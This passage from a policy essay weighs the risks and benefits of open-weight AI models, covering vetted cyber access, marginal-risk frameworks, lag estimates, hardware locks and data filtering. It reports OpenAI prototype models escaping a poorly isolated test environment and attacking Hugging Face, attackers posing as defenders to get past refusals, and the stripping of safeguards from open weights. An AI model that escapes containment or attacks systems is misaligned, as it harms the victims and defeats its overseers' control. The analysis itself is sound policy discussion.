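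People drew different lessons from the episode at the time. Sacks wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". In a post on X, Delangue called for "more powerful models without restrictions" for all defenders. His company was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised security teams to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack happens.

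### Would vetted access have worked?

According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, security professionals could already apply to a programme for fewer refusals around the time of the attack. Applicants had to show a legitimate defensive purpose, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, it could have expected an answer by Wednesday. The analysis took only hours, so the programme would have been useful mainly to a company that had already joined.

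Even an approved company would have faced some limits. The programme didn't cover Fable, one of the models Hugging Face tried. Approved users still couldn't get help with some categories of work, such as code for ransomware and for stealing data in bulk, and Anthropic warned that they might have legitimate work refused too. The programme also required customers to let Anthropic retain their data. Hugging Face would therefore have had to let Anthropic keep a log full of references to Hugging Face's credentials, although this is less dangerous once the credentials have been cancelled.

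OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted programme only after the attack. If it had done so earlier, it might have been able to offer Hugging Face a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that carried out the attack. The published accounts name only Anthropic's models as having refused, so we don't know whether another company's model would have accepted the work.

The refusals are hard to eliminate because attackers can pose as defenders. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* noted that, in recent attacks, criminals had got models to help by presenting the attacks as defensive work. A filter that reads only the text cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker who sends the same exploit code with the same explanation, so the provider has to find out who is asking. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, told CNA that American laboratories should therefore change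 how they allocate access rather than abandon their safeguards. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London stressed instead that restrictions put legitimate defenders at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models.

Anthropic has since widened its programme. It now offers a tier called Defense Access that expressly covers incident response and malware analysis, and individuals such as volunteer software maintainers can apply for it. In the October 2026 version, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved users also get a Mythos model, but the target time for a decision or a request for more information is seven business days, up from two. Anthropic may refuse organisations it can't verify, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It can also withdraw access.

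Hugging Face could therefore probably have done most of the analysis with vetted access obtained in advance, and with a stronger model than GLM 5.2 if today's programme had existed then. But the data would not have stayed in-house. Vetted access would also do little for an organisation that first thinks about such tools on the night of an attack. But a small hospital in that position is unlikely to have the computers or staff to run a large open-weight model either. It would need help from a security company, which could apply for vetted access itself.

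### Many examiners

The second premise applies an old argument about open-source software to AI models. The signatories write that a broad community can examine open-weight models, "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". The vulnerabilities they mean are sometimes flaws in ordinary software, which people can find with a model's help, and sometimes flaws in the model itself.

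More people with good models will find more bugs in ordinary software, but this makes users safer only if someone has time to fix them. The Linux kernel developers were overwhelmed and often didn't have time.

The premise is partly right for flaws in models. An academic who has the weights can study a model's internal calculations, repeat an experiment exactly and keep testing after the developer stops offering the model, all without the developer's permission. Critics of Anthropic who wanted to test Mythos Preview did not have that option.

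Flaws in an open-weight model's safeguards are hard to fix after release. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes the model give instructions for a cyberattack, the developer can publish a corrected version, but a criminal will keep the old copy. The developer of a closed model can correct the flaw for everyone at once. People install browser patches to protect themselves, but a model's safeguards mostly protect other people from its user, so a criminal has little reason to install the corrected version.

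The premise is more convincing for flaws that harm the user, such as giving wrong medical answers or leaking private data, because the people who run the model have good reason to install a better version.

### Closed models that fail

The third premise is true, and the Hugging Face attack is the best illustration of it. The models that broke in belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its most advanced systems closed, and they escaped from an environment that OpenAI had described as highly isolated. OpenAI was also slow to understand what had happened. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it had been affected too. It recognised its own models as the attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, after contacting Hugging Face about leaked credentials and learning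 that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Schneier asked why the American government wasn't prosecuting OpenAI, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from a student's experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. He added that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

But the failures of closed models don't show that open ones are safer. To compare them, we need to know how often each kind causes harm, how serious the harm is, and what anyone can do afterwards. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it. It couldn't have done this with a model that thousands of people had downloaded. Publishing the prototype's weights would not have prevented the escape, which happened because the model was tested without the usual safeguards in a poorly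 isolated environment.

The signatories also mention that people can breach closed models. A thief who steals a model's weights gets what an open release would have given to everybody. This is a reason for developers to guard their weights well, but it would justify publishing them only if theft were so likely that attackers would soon have them anyway. Secret theft by one government might even be worse than an open release in one respect, because defenders would not know about it and would have no copy of their own.

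### Single points of failure

Events a few weeks earlier had also supported the fourth premise. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Three days later, after reports that users could get around its safeguards, the Trump administration ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone, Gizmodo reported. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

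Defenders who relied on these models lost them overnight. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. An industry source quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction can slow patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

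An alternative is to use several closed models from different companies. Suppose a security team can use three providers, each unavailable 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are unavailable at once 0.0008% of the time (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02), or about four minutes a year. But if a single cause always disables all three together, the team has no model 2% of the time, or about seven days a year.

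A technical fault at one AI provider rarely affects another, but a government order can affect several, and companies with similar safety policies may refuse the same requests. In June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol. A security team therefore has good reason to keep a model that nobody else can switch off, even if it normally uses a better closed one.

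This supports having some capable open-weight models, but not necessarily the most capable ones, because a backup can be useful even if it is worse than the system it replaces. GLM 5.2 served as such a backup for Hugging Face.

Open weights can also create another kind of dependence. If thousands of companies build on the same free model, a hidden weakness in it affects all of them, and nobody can correct every copy centrally. And if the best open-weight models come from one country, a fear that evidently lay behind the letter, that country's companies can stop publishing them whenever they like. Existing copies would still work but gradually fall behind.

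### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control.

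The greater of the two fears he described is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. This fear applies whether or not the model has open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

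His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be seriously misaligned, pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. He considers open weights potentially riskier here because they are hard to safeguard or monitor, and nobody can withdraw them. But he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would achieve nothing, because the ban is unlikely to cover terrorists and criminals.

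Amodei proposed three measures instead. The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. AI models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power to train them, and China can make only a limited number of advanced chips. He infers from this that China cannot build better models than the United States without American chips.

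Amodei's second measure is action against industrial-scale distillation. His third would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the testing to be global and thinks even China might agree to it, because it has its own reasons to prevent biological weapons made with AI.

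GLM 5.2 complicates the argument about chips. James (2026), in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, reported that the model runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei and that its developer, Z.ai, is on an American blacklist. Restrictions evidently didn't stop Z.ai from producing a model good enough to help attackers as well as defenders. This is compatible with Amodei's claim that China can't overtake the United States without American chips, but it suggests that chip controls would do less about his second fear, since a model doesn't have to be the world's best to help a criminal.

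Amodei rejects the core of the signatories' case for safety. He doesn't accept that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access must favour defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives the example of biology, where defence can take years. He wants tests to settle the question for each model. He also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training open-weight models to be safer, so he doesn't regard the problem as hopeless.

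The signatories write that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety and never use the word "necessarily", so their claim is compatible with openness being a poor path in biology. Their only examples of attack and defence come from cybersecurity, while Amodei's main example comes from biology, so both could be right in their own field. They disagree more about what to do under uncertainty. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to test a model before it can harm anyone. Waiting for harm is a reasonable policy for a product that a company can recall, but the signatories concede that open weights cannot be recalled.

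### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer might send a strong model 500,000 programming problems, record its answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model gains some of the strong model's skill for much less money, because its developer doesn't have to repeat all the training that produced the skill.

Companies often use distillation on their own models to make cheaper versions. Amodei objects to "industrial-scale" distillation, meaning large operations that copy American models with the backing of an authoritarian state. He argues that these operations let China evade part of the effect of chip controls. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but can't make them better.

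The two sides are closer on distillation than on safety. The signatories defend it as a normal method, but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern that targeted legal and commercial rules should address. Amodei endorsed this wording. Kratsios also distinguished legitimate distillation from large-scale covert copying. The line between them is hard to draw, since a seller may be unable to tell whether a company is buying a million answers to evaluate a model or to copy it.

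Distillation also weakens the division between closed and open models. A rival can buy access to a closed model, train a similar model on enough of its answers, and publish the weights. If Kratsios was right about Kimi K3, some abilities that Anthropic offered only through its service became available for anyone to download, without Anthropic's agreement. A laboratory that wants to keep a dangerous skill out of open models therefore has to guard its weights and also limit who can buy answers that display the skill.

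### Does Anthropic's position protect its business?

Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its sales. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation close to a trillion dollars, and free models of nearly the same quality make it harder to charge high prices. Amodei answered that a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He opposed such a ban, which counts in his favour because that measure would have helped Anthropic most directly.

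Still, each of his three proposals could benefit Anthropic. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Action against distillation protects its product, though critics told Axios that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about copying, having paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic could also afford mandatory testing more easily because it already runs such tests.

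Testing might also restrict open weights more than Amodei's statement suggests. Suppose a regulator requires every model to be safe even after a determined user has tried to remove its safeguards. A closed model could pass if its developer can detect and block such users. An open-weight model with the same abilities might fail, because nobody can block users once they have downloaded it. A rule that applies equally to both kinds could then effectively ban the most capable open models. Amodei could reply that this is the correct result if such a model is more dangerous, and the signatories would answer that the regulator should also consider the harm to defenders who have to go without it.

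Amodei's opponents deserve the same scrutiny. On the day of his statement, Nvidia started an Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other members to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia would gain from chip sales whether or not that description is accurate. OpenAI signed the letter, but by November 2026 it was offering its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The model had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox in tests. OpenAI thus chose the same kind of vetted access for defenders as Anthropic, the only leading laboratory that hadn't signed.

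## Weights that cannot be recalled and the risk they add

Amodei and the signatories of the industry letter agree that a developer can't recall published weights. Nobody can recall a published paper either, but a paper about browser flaws helps only readers with the skill to apply it. Someone who downloads a capable model can rent computers to run it and ask it in plain language to search a browser for flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the price of one long simulated attack on a company's network at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The same attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

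Weights also stay useful to attackers after people fix any particular flaw, and further training can make them more dangerous. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. By Z.ai's own count, the extra training raised the number of ExploitGym tasks the model completed within two hours each from 29 to 105. Few criminals have a laboratory's staff and computing power, but anyone who did could have started from the same public weights.

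Restricting who may download a model doesn't help much once copies exist. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer can ask websites to stop offering a model, but people who already have it can keep sharing it.

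Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the developer's safeguards. Its filters and account bans no longer apply, and users can usually undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI wrote that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

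### "At least not initially"

In 2023, Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should not openly release some models likely to appear in the near future, "at least not initially". They accepted that open release had done more good than harm until then. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some future models could help people cause extreme harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or on critical infrastructure.
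2. Publishing the weights of such models would help attackers more than defenders.
3. Developers can get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors.

The second premise doesn't match experience with open-source software. Seger and colleagues argue that attackers can remove a model's safeguards, train it to do new things, and learn about weaknesses they couldn't easily have found themselves. Defenders need a lot of time and money to study a model's flaws, often have no simple fix, and can't make anyone install one. These reasons are plausible, but Seger and colleagues had no measurements of how much either side would gain.

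The word "initially" makes their position more moderate than a ban. They expected that some of these models might become safe to publish once safety methods and society's defences had improved. They also wanted developers to test what a model could do after someone had retrained it. Testing GLM-5.2 only as released, for example, would have missed most of what further training added in GLM-5.3.

### Risk compared with what?

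Kapoor and colleagues object that many warnings about open models describe a danger without saying how much of it the models add. An open model may explain something about a pathogen that is also on Wikipedia. They therefore ask for evidence of the marginal risk that a release adds, and set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
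2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete. They thought Seger and colleagues had described neither the existing risk from hacking nor evidence that open models would add to it. They stressed that an incomplete study can still be right. Some of the 25 people who wrote the paper worked for organisations that favour openness, including Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, but the steps can lead to either conclusion.

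Under the framework, openness added risk for one kind of misuse, making fake sexual images of real people. People have long made these with Photoshop, but open image generators let people without that skill make them quickly. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast this with a closed Microsoft model that the company could fix quickly after people used it to make fake nude images of Taylor Swift.

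In their worked example from computer security, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and defenders had layered protections and paid rewards for reports. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to find flaws. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell whether a user wanted to fix a flaw or exploit it. Their judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

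### One browser attack in six steps

The newer evidence mostly concerns a slightly different threat, in which attackers use published fixes to develop attacks. Suppose a criminal gang wants to steal files from Firefox users. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so the gang can read a security fix before the update containing it reaches users.

Some of this risk existed before open models could help attackers. Skilled people have long studied patches to work out how to exploit the flaws they fix, but few have the expertise. Closed models already reduce the need for it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits on its own for eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. A criminal gang would still need access to such a model and a way around its safeguards. Firefox's existing defences are automatic updates and a sandbox that confines malicious code.

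In October 2026, Epoch AI produced evidence for the fourth step. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public changes made since. The model built an attack that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. It succeeded against all six releases the researchers tried, from 17 September to 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the cost as roughly $1,000 per release.

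Defence was fairly easy in one respect, because all six attacks relied on the same unpublished flaw in the sandbox, which the model found again each time. Mozilla closed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Since the six successes shared a flaw, they are weaker evidence about future versions than six unrelated attacks would be. Mozilla could also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Not every organisation can react so quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, an AI safety specialist, who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

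The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts, so the result may not apply to every browser. Nobody knows how many gangs would try it. A security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help them, but those discussions don't establish how many attacks have taken place.

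"Low" no longer seems right for this threat. GLM-5.3 gave anyone with $1,000 an ability that had required rare expertise or access to a closed model. The framework still works, but the assumptions behind its 2024 conclusion about hacking are now weaker. The demand for evidence is more persuasive in biology, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit.

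### When every release adds a little

A low marginal risk can be misleading when the baseline keeps changing. Suppose 5 gangs can carry out the Firefox attack without AI, 15 can do it by tricking closed models, and 40 could do it with a new open-weight model. The release adds 35 gangs compared with a world without AI, and 25 compared with one that has only closed models. If a rival has already published an equally good model, the release adds almost none.

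Now suppose that ten developers in turn publish a slightly better model, and each model enables three more gangs. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but together the releases have enabled 30 more gangs. Reflection's comparison of its new model with Kimi K3 has this weakness. A developer could avoid it by also comparing its model with what attackers could do at a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

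Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their steps don't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and don't weigh a model's risks against its benefits, so they can't settle whether to publish it. Seger and colleagues would not release the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model until such questions are settled. A developer who finds evidence of danger after publishing the weights can't recall them.

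Z.ai briefly delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. It offered the model through its own service from 14 August and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai said its own search had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and that only 53 of the flaws were public when it announced the model. Volunteers probably couldn't fix most of them in two weeks, and anyone who downloaded the weights could then look for the rest.

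### How far open models lag behind

Keeping a model's weights private protects the public only until somebody publishes a comparable model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That lag amounted to 8 points on its general index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI and AISI have also estimated how far open-weight models lag in hacking.

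| Estimate | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

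AISI warned in July that its figures didn't predict whether open models would match the recent leap by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3, an open model, soon did so on one benchmark. In Anthropic's tests, it produced complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic has a commercial interest in alarm about Chinese open models, although it would gain little by exaggerating how well they compete with its own. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag, which also used GLM-5.3, is probably a better guide to hacking in general because it combines several benchmarks.

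### Is the lag long enough for a patch or a vaccine?

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have equally good open ones. Whether it is long enough depends on the defence. Suppose a company takes 71 days to patch a flaw, as Google did for the Pixel 10, and another 10% of all users install the patch each week. Everyone has it after 71 + 70 = 141 days. A four-month lag (about 122 days) would be 19 days too short, while a seven-month lag (about 213 days) would leave 72 days to find the flaw before work on the patch has to start.

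Some defenders can work much faster. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release in April fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic knew of no fix for most of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects by November.

Mozilla had a head start, but GLM-5.3 still broke into Firefox that autumn. The work in April removed many old flaws, but Mozilla has to keep publishing fixes for newly found ones, and each fix can show attackers where to look. A few months of secrecy can help defenders clear a backlog, but it doesn't help much against attacks based on new fixes. For those, how quickly each update reaches users matters more.

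Vaccines take longer to develop. Even the exceptionally fast COVID-19 vaccines came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, four months longer than the longest lag for open models in AISI's latest estimate. Scientists can't start developing a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has made yet, but they could use a few months to improve defences that work against many pathogens, such as stockpiles of masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. We also don't know whether open models trail by the same amount in biology, because AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

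### Greenblatt on when to campaign

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that releasing the weights of some AI models would kill people, but he doesn't campaign against it. He takes this position in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, which considers what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He wrote it shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that the model had this ability.

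He estimated about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic. By his figure, COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. He called the estimate very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

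Greenblatt puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But he worries more about AI systems escaping human control. Outside researchers can study open-weight models in ways that closed services don't allow, and open releases make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these effects probably reduce the risk of losing control enough to outweigh the deaths.

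His conclusion depends heavily on how large that danger is. He expects AI to kill about 20% of people on average across possible futures, or roughly 1.6 billion. Open weights would then save more lives than they took if each year of releases reduced expected deaths by one part in 16,000. For someone who puts expected deaths at 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, the reduction would have to be one part in 80.

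One commenter thought open weights would increase existential risk by giving countries such as North Korea a model they couldn't build themselves. Another pointed out that safety researchers had barely used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with smaller ones, which are less dangerous to publish. Greenblatt admits that the benefits are uncertain and wouldn't campaign for such releases.

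He thinks people who share his main worry should avoid a fight with the many supporters of open weights, and instead press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly and remove dangerous virology from the training data. He thinks they should also support stricter checks on DNA orders. They can still say plainly that they consider a release unacceptably dangerous, which he doesn't count as campaigning.

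Greenblatt would probably oppose open weights for models that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less sure about models that could significantly accelerate research on new biological weapons, but expects the danger to be much greater by the time they exist. Even so, he doubts that campaigning against their release would be worthwhile, because companies and governments probably wouldn't want to publish such models. Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3 is some evidence against relying on that reluctance, although hacking isn't one of the capabilities he uses as a threshold.

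### Alexander on waiting for a first harm

Scott Alexander also wants to avoid a political fight, but expects governments to act after the first serious damage. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he recommends telling people "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action". In his view, the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but readily accepts restrictions after one. He therefore thinks campaigners should demand action in advance only when waiting for the first harm would be too late. He believes it would be too late for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions, but not for criminals with open-weight models.

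This plan works only if harm arrives in small steps. Alexander argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. At the earlier stage, he suggests, someone might kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

For hacking, the premise is fairly plausible. Criminals attack people every day, so a better tool would probably cause many moderate losses before a catastrophic one. But capabilities may not improve in small steps. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2, which was released only two months earlier.

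Bioterrorism is so rare that the warning might never come. Alexander calls this the strongest objection to his view. Going from twice as effective to about a thousand times takes nine doublings. If one doubling took four months, the whole process would take three years. If terrorists made an AI-assisted attempt once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in that time would be

1 − e^(−3/5) ≈ 0.45, or about 45%.

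With one attempt a year, it would be about 95%. These rates are invented, and Alexander expects attempts to become more common as AI makes them easier. He also thinks hacking alone would get the public's attention.

The size of the first successful attack matters too, because with a contagious pathogen it could be catastrophic. Alexander notes that the median death toll in a list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero, and that common agents such as anthrax don't spread from person to person. But a median is a poor measure of the risk from rare disasters. If 999 attacks killed nobody and one killed 30 million people, the median would still be zero, while the average would be 30,000.

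A ban would also leave existing copies in circulation. That might be tolerable if the model used in the first attack were only slightly dangerous. But if the attack came a year after that model's release, developers might already have published several stronger ones. Alexander's plan therefore requires the first harm to come before anyone publishes the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, not just before the catastrophe itself. Developers in China, which he says produces the best open-weight models, would also have to agree to the ban or be forced to follow it.

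### Russell's locks in chips

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wants the means of control to be in place before such models spread. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with ERR Novaator, he accepts that open-source software is often more secure than the technology giants' own. But he warns that within a year open-weight models may be so capable that publishing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. He sees hardware as the only solution because nobody can stop software from spreading. Manufacturers would build chips with a safety lock that users couldn't remove. For AI agents, he also wants a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model couldn't crack, disable or delete when it copies itself.

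A chip could be designed to run a large model only if the model's file has a valid digital signature from an approved inspector. Changing the weights would invalidate the signature, so the chip wouldn't run a version whose safeguards a criminal had removed. If the chip also checked regularly for withdrawn signatures, an inspector could in effect recall a model that people had already downloaded, which none of the other proposals allows.

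It would take a long time, though, because chips already sold have no such lock and will keep working for years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI within about a year, so manufacturers would have to put locks in ordinary gaming computers as well as in data centres. Chinese manufacturers would need to take part too, since GLM-5.2 already runs on Huawei's chips. Whoever controlled the signatures could also switch off anyone's AI, and many people use open weights to avoid depending on a central authority in this way.

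### Open weights without the dangerous knowledge

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* explains that even someone who removes all of a model's refusals will get little help from it if it lacks the knowledge to do what they ask.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without documents related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, which the University of Oxford (2025) equated to as many as 25,000 scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

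The models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore gives less protection against an attacker who can find the right papers but needs help understanding them. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology data might cut the risk from open-weight models to a half or a third. The models were also small. GLM-5.3-Flash, the lighter version of Z.ai's model, has about 46 times as many parameters, at 320 billion.

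Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still train a useful programming assistant. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came from general improvements in code and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wanted a second version for a vetted virology laboratory would have to train it separately, at enormous cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this, called GRAM, which AE Studio and Anthropic developed together. During training, GRAM directs what the model learns about each dangerous subject into a separate module. The developer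 can then switch each module on or off, so one training run with four modules would give 16 versions.

In experiments with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a single model trained with GRAM behaved much like several models that each had a different subject filtered out. AE Studio says the removed knowledge stayed out when its researchers simulated attackers retraining the model. Retraining almost completely restored knowledge that a leading method had made a finished model "unlearn". AE Studio also reports that GRAM's advantage grew with model size.

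A developer could delete the modules on virology and hacking, publish the remaining weights, and offer the complete model to vetted users through its own service. The research is still preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its commercial models. The largest model in the experiments is far smaller than those that worry Amodei. A question on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows, or learn it again while people use it.

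## Partial disclosure and who decides on it

Partial disclosure falls between publishing everything and saying nothing. For example, a developer can publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version only to vetted users. Other forms include papers with the dangerous details removed, confidential reports to government, and official tests before release. In each case somebody decides who may know what, and everyone else has to trust that decision.

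### Redacted papers and bird flu

Scientists can redact a paper by publishing its conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The best-known attempt began in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

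In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone replicate the experiments. The board could not compel the journals to comply. The government said it was working on a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them.

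That system never came into use. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories and health ministries qualified, and then stop them from passing the details on. American export controls and freedom-of-information law were also obstacles. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks also wanted to know which mutations to look for. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

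In late March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The board no longer thought the details would immediately enable misuse, and it gave more weight to their value for monitoring outbreaks. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included.

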